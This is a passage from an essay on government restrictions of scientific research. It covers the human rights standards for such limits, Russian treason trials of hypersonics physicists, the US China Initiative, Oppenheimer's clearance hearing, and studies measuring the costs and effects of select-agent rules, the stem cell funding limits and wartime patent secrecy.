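Human rights law adds requirements that are easier to check. Under Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty of 1966, governments must respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Article 4 lets them limit the rights in the treaty on certain conditions. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) explains how these apply to science:

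1. The limit must be set out in law.
2. It must promote "the general welfare in a democratic society".
3. It must be compatible with the nature of the right, which the committee takes to mean that it must leave the core of the right intact and be proportionate. If several measures would work, the government must choose the least restrictive, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit.

Limits on the research process, such as rules to protect human subjects, can be necessary. The committee demands "a strict burden of justification" for limits on the content of research. This is close to the American standard that Evans and colleagues borrow and to the distinction between incidental and substantive restrictions.

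A government that punished scientists under a secret list of forbidden topics would fail the first condition, even if every topic were deadly, because nobody can obey a rule they haven't seen. The second condition is weaker. Article 4 doesn't list national security as a ground for limiting rights, and the companion treaty on civil and political rights does list it for limiting expression, but a government can easily argue that security is part of the general welfare.

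UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2017) accepts that research can contribute to mass destruction, and asks governments to combine public accountability with respect for researchers' autonomy. It recommends that scientists be able to withdraw from work that undermines human welfare or has dual uses, and that they have a right and a responsibility to report their concerns. A government that punishes scientists for warning about a danger is probably not trying to prevent it. The law article *Where have all the scientific and academic freedoms gone* calls the recommendation "only an imperfect blueprint" and argues for firmer limits on state intervention.

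The Covenant binds Russia. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Neither the committee's comment nor the recommendation is binding. For American cases, the test is therefore a standard of judgement rather than law.

### Cleared for publication, then convicted

Over eleven years, Russia's security service, the FSB, pursued eleven physicists for treason in connection with research on hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). Three have died, according to T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026). In the latest verdict, on 5 May 2026, a court in Novosibirsk sentenced Valery Zvegintsev, 82, and Vladislav Galkin, 71, to twelve and a half years each, but left them under house arrest until the verdict takes legal effect. Their appeal opened behind closed doors on 29 October, but the judges adjourned it so that doctors could examine Galkin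 (Kommersant, *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику*, 2026).

Russia uses hypersonic missiles in Ukraine, and any government would keep their design secret. T-invariant's *Hypersound silence* (2023) notes that the three scientists arrested at one Novosibirsk institute, including Zvegintsev, worked on secret projects as well as open international ones. An outsider therefore can't rule out that one of them revealed something from the secret work.

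But the state has shown the public almost no evidence that they did. According to Kommersant, the case against Zvegintsev and Galkin may rest on a gas dynamics article in an Iranian journal. The Moscow Times' *Russian Aerospace Scientist Jailed 12 Years for Treason* (2023) reports that the evidence in the earlier case of Valery Golubkin, who worked on a European project for a hypersonic passenger aircraft, included model vehicles and a European Space Agency engineer's business card. Russia's Supreme Court later ordered a retrial, but the sentence stood (Voice of Nigeria, *Russian Court Upholds Physicist's 12-Year Treason Sentence*).

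There is much testimony that officials had cleared the work. Trevelyan (2026) reports in *Two Russian hypersonic scientists get long jail terms at closed-door treason trial* that, according to supporters, the security services approved the two scientists' publications and foreign travel in advance. Golubkin's defenders say that three Russian commissions found no state secrets in the reports he sent abroad. In an open letter quoted by Worldcrunch, colleagues of the Novosibirsk scientists wrote that reviewers had checked all their material and found nothing restricted.

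These statements come from the defence, and a leak would still be harmful if someone had obtained the clearance by deceit or granted it carelessly. But according to The Insider's *Science behind bars*, every research institute has a department for secrecy, and scientists need its written approval before they speak at a conference. Ivan Pavlov, a lawyer who has defended many people accused of treason, says the FSB doesn't prosecute the people who gave the approvals. If the FSB believed those approvals had let missile secrets out of the country, it would have good reason to investigate them. In another case, the son of the laser physicist Dmitry Kolker says an FSB officer accompanied his father to China and made him lecture in Russian. The FSB later accused Kolker of giving China secrets and took him from a clinic to prison while he had advanced cancer. He died three days after his arrest.

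Hardly anyone outside the FSB could check its evidence. According to Pavlov, the FSB chooses the experts who decide whether material was secret. An expert for the defence needs a security clearance, which the FSB can withdraw, and losing it may mean losing her job. The lists of secret subjects are also secret, and Pavlov, who has seen many of them, says their wording is vague enough to fit almost anything. In Golubkin's case, specialists from the space agency, a missile design bureau and a military academy had written a report on whether his material was secret. His lawyers knew about it but had not seen it, according to TASS's *Accused of treason Golubkin handed over reports to HEXAFLY-INT project’s coordinator*. "Who are these experts?" the scientists in Novosibirsk asked in their letter, which The Moscow Times' *3 Russian Hypersonic Missile Scientists Jailed for Treason, Colleagues Say*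 (2023) translates. The Kremlin replied that the accusations were serious and gave no details.

Russian courts have sometimes resisted such prosecutions. In 1999 a court in St Petersburg acquitted Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer who had written about radioactive waste from submarines, partly because prosecutors had relied on secret and retroactive decrees. In 2003 a jury acquitted Valentin Danilov, a physicist accused of passing space technology to China, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict and a second jury convicted him. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Danilov v. Russia*, the FSB's own investigator ordered the expert examinations.

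The scientists also had no usable warning. After the Novosibirsk arrests, young researchers met the regional FSB and asked what they could safely do. T-invariant paraphrases the FSB's answer as "just work well and don't do anything bad".

The sentences suggest what investigators wanted instead.

| Scientist | Response to the charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Kuranov | Testified against at least one colleague | 7 years |
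| Roman Kovalev | Cooperated with investigators | 7 years |
| Anatoly Gubanov | Admitted guilt | 12 years |
| Valery Golubkin | Pleaded not guilty | 12 years |
| Valery Zvegintsev and Vladislav Galkin | Pleaded not guilty | 12.5 years each |
| Anatoly Maslov | Refused to cooperate | 14 years |
| Alexander Shiplyuk | Refused to cooperate | 15 years |

The pattern has exceptions. Gubanov's admission did not get him a shorter sentence than Golubkin's, and Vladimir Lapygin, the first of the eleven, received seven years when Russian courts were more lenient. But after Kuranov helped investigators build another case, he received a sentence well below the legal minimum of twelve years.

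Pavlov thinks FSB officers pursue these cases for promotion. He says they have watched suspects send material abroad and not stepped in, because a completed crime earns them more credit than an attempted one. He is a committed opponent of the FSB, but if he is right, the officers can't have been very worried about the material. The prosecutions fail the first condition of the human rights test, because nobody can follow secret rules that officials apply after approving the work.

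The treason charges look like pretexts, but it is less clear that they are persecution in the strict sense. Most of the men had served the Russian state for decades, and nothing suggests that the authorities objected to their opinions. A refugee lawyer might argue that a false treason charge attributes disloyalty to them, which can count as a political opinion. The cases are continuing, and in July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered the detention of another space researcher on treason charges (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations*, 2026).

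### A charge of hiding Chinese ties

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. Some of that espionage was real. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology. But when prosecutors charged academics, they usually accused them of hiding Chinese jobs, grants or income rather than of spying.

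Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a naturalised American, was arrested on 14 January 2021. Prosecutors alleged that he left Chinese affiliations out of a Department of Energy grant application and failed to report a foreign bank account. Andrew Lelling, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, told reporters that the allegations implied "loyalty to China" as well as greed. None of the charges concerned loyalty, and disloyalty is not in itself a crime.

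Unlike the Russian courts, the American court published the charges, so other people could answer them. Prosecutors had presented a large sum from a Chinese university as Chen's foreign funding, but MIT's president explained that it supported a collaboration with Chen's department. Energy Department officials reportedly told prosecutors that the application form had not required Chen to disclose the affiliations. In January 2022 the prosecutors dropped the case, saying they could no longer meet their burden of proof.

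Chen had little warning. On the day of his arrest, the White House ordered agencies to standardise their disclosure rules, in effect admitting that the existing ones were confusing. John Reece Roth, by contrast, went to prison after his university's export officer had told him not to take his data to China.

The other cases had mixed outcomes. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. That December a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offences and of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. An unclear form could not explain Lieber's false statements, because investigators had asked him directly.

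The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. A duty to disclose foreign funding is a reasonable incidental restriction. The initiative went wrong by choosing a country first and then looking for offences among researchers connected with it, which made a neutral rule fall mainly on people of Chinese descent. Open courts corrected the error in Chen's case, but only after he had spent a year under indictment and away from his laboratory.

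### Oppenheimer's clearance

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He faced no criminal charge, but he needed the clearance to advise the government on nuclear weapons. The commission's letter listed his communist friends and relatives, a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and his opposition in 1949 to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. His associations and the false story were relevant to whether the government could trust him with secrets, but his opposition to the programme was advice the government had asked him for.

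Oppenheimer at least received the charges in writing, and a board of three outsiders heard testimony from about forty witnesses in April and May 1954. But the board had spent a week beforehand reading his FBI file with the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer. Oppenheimer's chief lawyer had no clearance and couldn't read it. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's phone, listened to his calls with his lawyers, and passed what it heard to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who wanted him removed.

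Most of the evidence against Oppenheimer was old. The Atomic Energy Commission had known about his communist associations, and about the story he told security officers in 1943, when it cleared him in 1947. The main change since then was his advice on the hydrogen bomb, and no adviser could have guessed that an honest answer to an official question might later count against his clearance.

The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners upheld the result four to one on 29 June, but they left the hydrogen bomb out of their reasons and relied on his character and associations. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day. The commission could have kept him away from secrets by no longer consulting him and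 letting the contract lapse, so the hearing fails the requirement to use the least restrictive measure.

The security case against Oppenheimer had some basis, because he had lied in 1943. He also kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study and could publish whatever wasn't secret. But the commission publicly disgraced him at least partly for giving an opinion that powerful officials disliked. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

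### When the evidence is itself dangerous

A government can object that these requirements are impossible to meet. To prove that a paper would help someone make a plague, officials may have to explain how, and the explanation could be more dangerous than the paper. Even confirming which paragraph matters can give a secret away, as the lawsuit over *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article did. If officials must publish their evidence, they will sometimes have to either disclose how to make a weapon or let someone else disclose it.

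The usual answer is to let outsiders with security clearances examine the evidence in private. Their review is worth much more if an independent court appoints them, the accusing agency can't revoke their clearances, and one of them is assigned to challenge the government's case. Oppenheimer's board consisted of cleared outsiders, and the experts in the Russian cases had clearances too, but that wasn't enough, because the accusing side chose them and the accused had no one with equal access to argue back.

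Britain has tried something like this since 1997. In some national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of someone who may not see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss it with that person, who may be the only one who knows the innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. Under that rule, the FSB would have had to tell Golubkin which statements in his reports were secret.

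American criminal courts put more pressure on the government. Under a 1980 law, prosecutors can ask a judge to replace classified documents with summaries. If the judge decides that summaries wouldn't allow a fair trial, and the government still refuses to disclose the documents, the judge can dismiss the charges. A few guilty people may go free as a result, but the risk of dismissal should discourage prosecutors from using secrecy to hide a weak case.

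Delay can work when the danger is temporary. Evans and colleagues describe how researchers who had found a new strain of botulinum toxin with no known antitoxin agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. They published it in June 2015, after tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. Anyone could then examine the withheld sequence and judge whether the secrecy was justified. Delay is much less useful for a virus with no prospect of a vaccine, since the evidence might stay dangerous for decades.

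Evans and colleagues would also let governments move the most dangerous projects to agencies that can classify them from the start, which many defenders of open research prefer too. Researchers with clearance could still check one another's results. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright told Congress in 2014 that the country should cut its roughly 1,500 high-containment laboratories to between 25 and 50. Evans and colleagues suggest confining the riskiest work to a few sites or even one. Researchers there might have to give up public credit for their discoveries. Secrecy can also hold back an industry, as some historians think it did with civilian nuclear power. The arrangement wouldn't cover private laboratories that take no government money.

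Much of the evidence that exposes a pretext can be published safely, though. The Russian government could publish the certificates that cleared Zvegintsev's articles, or say that none existed, without revealing anything about missiles. A court can disclose who chose the experts, what the rules said at the time, and whether anyone else did the same thing without being charged. The secret part of a case is often a technical question, such as whether a method would work, and specialists with security clearance could report a yes or no.

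Officials should also need stronger evidence for harsher measures. When secret evidence turns out to be wrong, a scientist whose experiment was postponed has lost time and perhaps a discovery, while one who was imprisoned may die there innocent. It seems reasonable to let an independent closed panel halt a project on evidence the researcher can't see, as long as the halt expires unless the panel renews it. But nobody should go to prison on evidence that neither they nor someone acting for them has been able to challenge.

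## What restrictions have achieved and what they have cost

A government that has good evidence of a danger and acts in good faith can still choose a restriction that does more harm than good. To measure a restriction's effects, researchers have to estimate what scientists would have done without it, usually by following a similar group it didn't affect. They have done this for a handful of restrictions, and have learned much more about the harm these caused than about any disasters they prevented.

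### Topics scientists leave alone

Kempner and colleagues asked scientists what research they avoided, and published partial results in *Science* in 2005. The study had no comparison group. One drug researcher's team had decided against studying a treatment that rewards cocaine users with vouchers for clean urine samples. The researcher thought the treatment worked very well but dreaded seeing it on the front page of the local paper. A microbiologist avoided research on primates for fear of violent animal rights activists. A sociologist said they would not have studied genetics and IQ for a billion dollars. A psychology student changed her thesis because she couldn't find a company that would let her ask its staff about sexual harassment.

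The scientists could easily name formal bans, such as those on human cloning, but by their own accounts informal pressure affected them more. About 39% said they or their colleagues had dropped or withheld work because it contradicted the accepted views of their own discipline. An activist accused one psychologist of "murderous behavior" over an anonymous survey of people with HIV. The police and his university backed him, but he still became more inclined to ask about sexual behaviour in past years, because learning of recent incidents might create a duty to report.

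These interviews can't show how much research was lost. The interviewer told participants the study was about forbidden knowledge, which probably brought such stories to mind. Scientists can also be wrong about what is forbidden. One microbiologist said that nobody in their right mind would apply for a grant on the genetics of race, but by 2011 researchers were actively studying it.

### The price of an anthrax paper

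In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five Americans. Congress then tightened the rules on "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on an official list. Laboratories that keep them must register and accept inspections, and the government vets their staff. A scientist who meets these conditions may ask any question about anthrax, so the rules are close to an incidental restriction.

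Dias and colleagues (2010) compared American research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and isn't on the list, as a comparison. The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose after the rules took effect because funding rose, but each paper cost much more. The table takes their figures from Morse (2015), *Pathogen Security*.

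| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would have risen to 1.5 times its earlier level anyway, something else multiplied it by a further 3.7 for anthrax papers and a further 1.5 for Ebola papers.

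The rules may be only part of the explanation. Morse objects that Dias and colleagues didn't consider what kind of research people were doing, or the rising cost of animals and animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. He adds that universities were making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants. That should have affected *Klebsiella* research as well, however. A sudden increase in funding can also lower output per dollar for a while, since new laboratories take years to build. Morse's objections are reasonable, although he worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, and co-chaired the committee that designed its first version.

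Dias and colleagues also found that authors came and went faster in select agent research than in *Klebsiella* research. Cooperation with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax studies that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators working with select agents agreed that the government should regulate them, though such a survey can easily miss people who quit because of the rules.

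### Stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists usually destroy an embryo to start a new supply, called a line. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money. The field received its first federal grants under the policy, so it was restrictive mainly compared with what scientists had expected.

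In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how often papers from inside and outside the United States cited 16 founding papers. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but that the policy didn't affect. If American scientists fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was probably to blame.

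In 2002 and 2003, American follow-up research on stem cells was 59% lower than the comparison predicted. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007. Other institutions recovered only in part, but the top 25 universities recovered almost completely. Harvard, for example, had raised about $50 million from donors for its stem cell institute by 2006, and it kept the restricted work physically separate from federally funded research. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001.

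Some of the decline came too early for the policy to have caused it. American output was already down by half in 2001, although few studies begun after August would have been published that year. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged researchers. Because their method compares the United States with other countries, it can't show whether foreign scientists did the missing American work or nobody did. It also misses any line of research so new that it didn't cite the founding papers.

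The policy's purpose was to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of more embryos, and it could do that even while the research recovered. For a government that wanted to stop the research itself, the recovery would be a failure.

### Eleven thousand secret inventions

During the Second World War the US Patent Office issued over 11,000 secrecy orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and in November 1945 it lifted most of those still in force. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this episode to measure how secrecy affects invention. He compared firms that had all received at least one order, according to the share of their wartime applications that became secret. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose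 patents mostly stayed secret after the war.

The firms with the highest shares were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Most of the effect came from small firms and firms without wartime research contracts. Secrecy also held back other inventors. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which had typically stayed secret for longer.

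Gross also searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference was gone.

A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping the results secret. Gross thinks a real fall in research is more likely, because large firms find it easier to rely on trade secrets and the effect was stronger among small ones. The Du Pont evidence comes from one company, and he can't tell whether its rivals sold something just as good.

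He also found that the orders seem to have worked. New terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in print until the war ended. In a passage that NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* quotes, he credits the orders only "as part of the security policies in place during the war", which also included press censorship. Keeping a term out of print doesn't prove that the enemy never learned it, since spies can use unpublished sources. But few other restrictions have even this much evidence that they worked as intended.

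### Scientists with ties to China

The China Initiative seems to have changed what people studied, although it did not forbid any line of research. Under it, the Justice Department prosecuted academics, mostly for hiding Chinese funding or jobs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, followed 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013, and compared them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries.

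From 2019 the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison, and they moved further from their usual topics. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, against 5% of the others. Changing topic generally reduced the loss of funding, but not for junior scientists or scientists of Asian descent. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, those who changed topic lost even more funding. Li and colleagues say that Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whom prosecutors wrongly charged, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

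Some of this money may have been lost because scientists stopped applying for it. A survey in *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) drew about 1,300 replies from scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, 45% were avoiding federal grant applications and 61% were considering leaving the country. The researchers also tracked scientists' moves through the addresses on more than 200 million papers, and found that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the initiative began. Two-thirds of those who left went to China.

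The initiative did not cause all of this. Departures had been rising before 2018, and the pandemic, stricter visa rules and China's own recruitment all affected scientists with Chinese ties more than their colleagues. Frightened people may also have been more likely to answer the survey, and most of those who consider leaving will probably stay. In a separate survey, Jenny Lee found that the people thinking of leaving were mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary visas, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. But if the initiative caused even a modest part of the increase in departures, it helped move expertise to China, which it was meant to prevent.

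### Thefts that never happened

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to white supremacists, opened an account with a microbe supplier by faxing false details on a fake letterhead, then ordered plague bacteria by phone. No law forbade him to own them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead. The next year Congress passed the law that led to the first select agent rules. According to Morse, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that the sample had been destroyed at a shipping depot.

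That is a good record, but it is weak evidence that the rules prevented thefts. Nobody kept a comparable count before the rules. If someone would have stolen an agent once every five years on average without them, there would still have been about a 25% chance of seven years without a theft. The rules also do little against insiders, and the FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from an army scientist with legitimate access. Someone with microbiology training can also isolate many of the listed agents from nature.

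The benefits of a restriction are even harder to observe when the disaster it guards against is rare. The 2014 pause in federal funding for certain virus experiments lasted three years. If ten laboratories would otherwise have done the work, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of starting a pandemic (the highest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates), the pause had about a 3% chance of preventing one. If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, the pause saved 600,000 lives on average, but there was a 97% chance that no pandemic would have happened without it. Fouchier's estimate of the risk is so much lower that, on average, the pause would have saved almost nobody.

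### Graphite, spies and cloned babies

Nuclear secrecy has a longer record, including one possible success. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded that it wouldn't work. Germany's project relied on heavy water instead and never had enough. Fermi's paper might have corrected the mistake. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the impurities anyway, and army officials seem to have decided that purer graphite would cost too much. The American silence also alerted Georgy Flyorov in the Soviet Union.

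Soviet spies inside the American bomb project passed on much of what secrecy was supposed to protect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had produced a design that experts thought would work, though they had no plutonium to build it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, but treaties, alliances and controls on nuclear material account for at least part of the difference. This record supports controlling nuclear material more strongly than it supports keeping research secret.

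Moratoria are no easier to judge. The one on recombinant DNA probably prevented no disaster, since none followed when scientists resumed the work and regulators relaxed the rules. It was still a sensible precaution, because it did little harm and nobody knew at the time whether the work was safe. Kempner and colleagues point out that moratoria also reassure the public and help scientists avoid outside regulation, so they are useful to scientists even when the danger turns out to be imaginary.

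No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human anywhere, including in the American states that never banned cloning. Those states don't show what would happen without restrictions, because the federal drug regulator claims the power to stop human cloning there. But cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, which would discourage most doctors from trying to clone a human even if it were legal.

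### Delay, relocation and abandonment

A fall in a country's research output can mean that scientists are waiting, have moved or have given up. In 2010 a US court temporarily stopped federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Of 370 researchers surveyed later, 50 were delaying their plans and 34 were shifting away from the work, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. A count of the next year's papers would hardly have distinguished the two groups.

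Whether ending research, pausing it or moving it abroad reduces the risk depends on the kind of hazard. The chance that a virus escapes grows with every year that a laboratory works on it. Closing a laboratory for good removes its share of the risk, and pausing its work removes that share for the length of the pause. If the scientists move abroad, the total risk stays the same, or rises if their new laboratory is less careful.

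If anyone can copy a method, one success anywhere may be enough to create the hazard. If nine out of ten laboratories give up, the tenth will probably still find the method, only later. The delay may allow time for a defence, but preventing the hazard entirely would require every capable group to stop permanently. None of the restrictions in these studies came close to achieving that. Individuals and firms abandoned topics, sometimes for good, but others continued the research.

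### What each side can claim

People who want to leave research open have good evidence that restrictions affect bystanders. Inventors who had never received a secrecy order lost the chance to build on other people's secret patents, and scientists whom nobody had accused stopped applying for grants. The stem cell study also supports the warning that researchers will find a way round a national limit, at least if they have rich universities or foreign partners. But restrictions do sometimes work. American stem cell research fell sharply for several years, and wartime inventions mostly stayed out of print. Strict safeguards did not end research on anthrax, although they probably made it more expensive.

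Supporters of restriction can fairly claim that governments can slow a field down, but they can't yet show that doing so has prevented a catastrophe or that a worldwide ban would hold. No study here covers a field whose ordinary work was made a crime, so Scher's guess that criminal penalties would cut AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level remains untested. The 2001 funding limit, a much milder measure, left American stem cell research at its lowest point at about 40% of the level the comparison predicted.

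The harm to people from lost research is just as uncertain. These researchers counted papers, citations, patents and grants, but did not measure effects on patients. A missing paper might have led to a cure or gone unread.

Officials could learn more by counting near misses, which are far more common than disasters. The 727 reports on select agents included 639 releases, or about 91 a year. If a new safety rule halved the true number of releases, officials would see the change within a year or two, especially if some laboratories adopted the rule earlier than others. But laboratories would have to be able to report accidents without fear of losing their funding, or the count would fall because people had stopped reporting.
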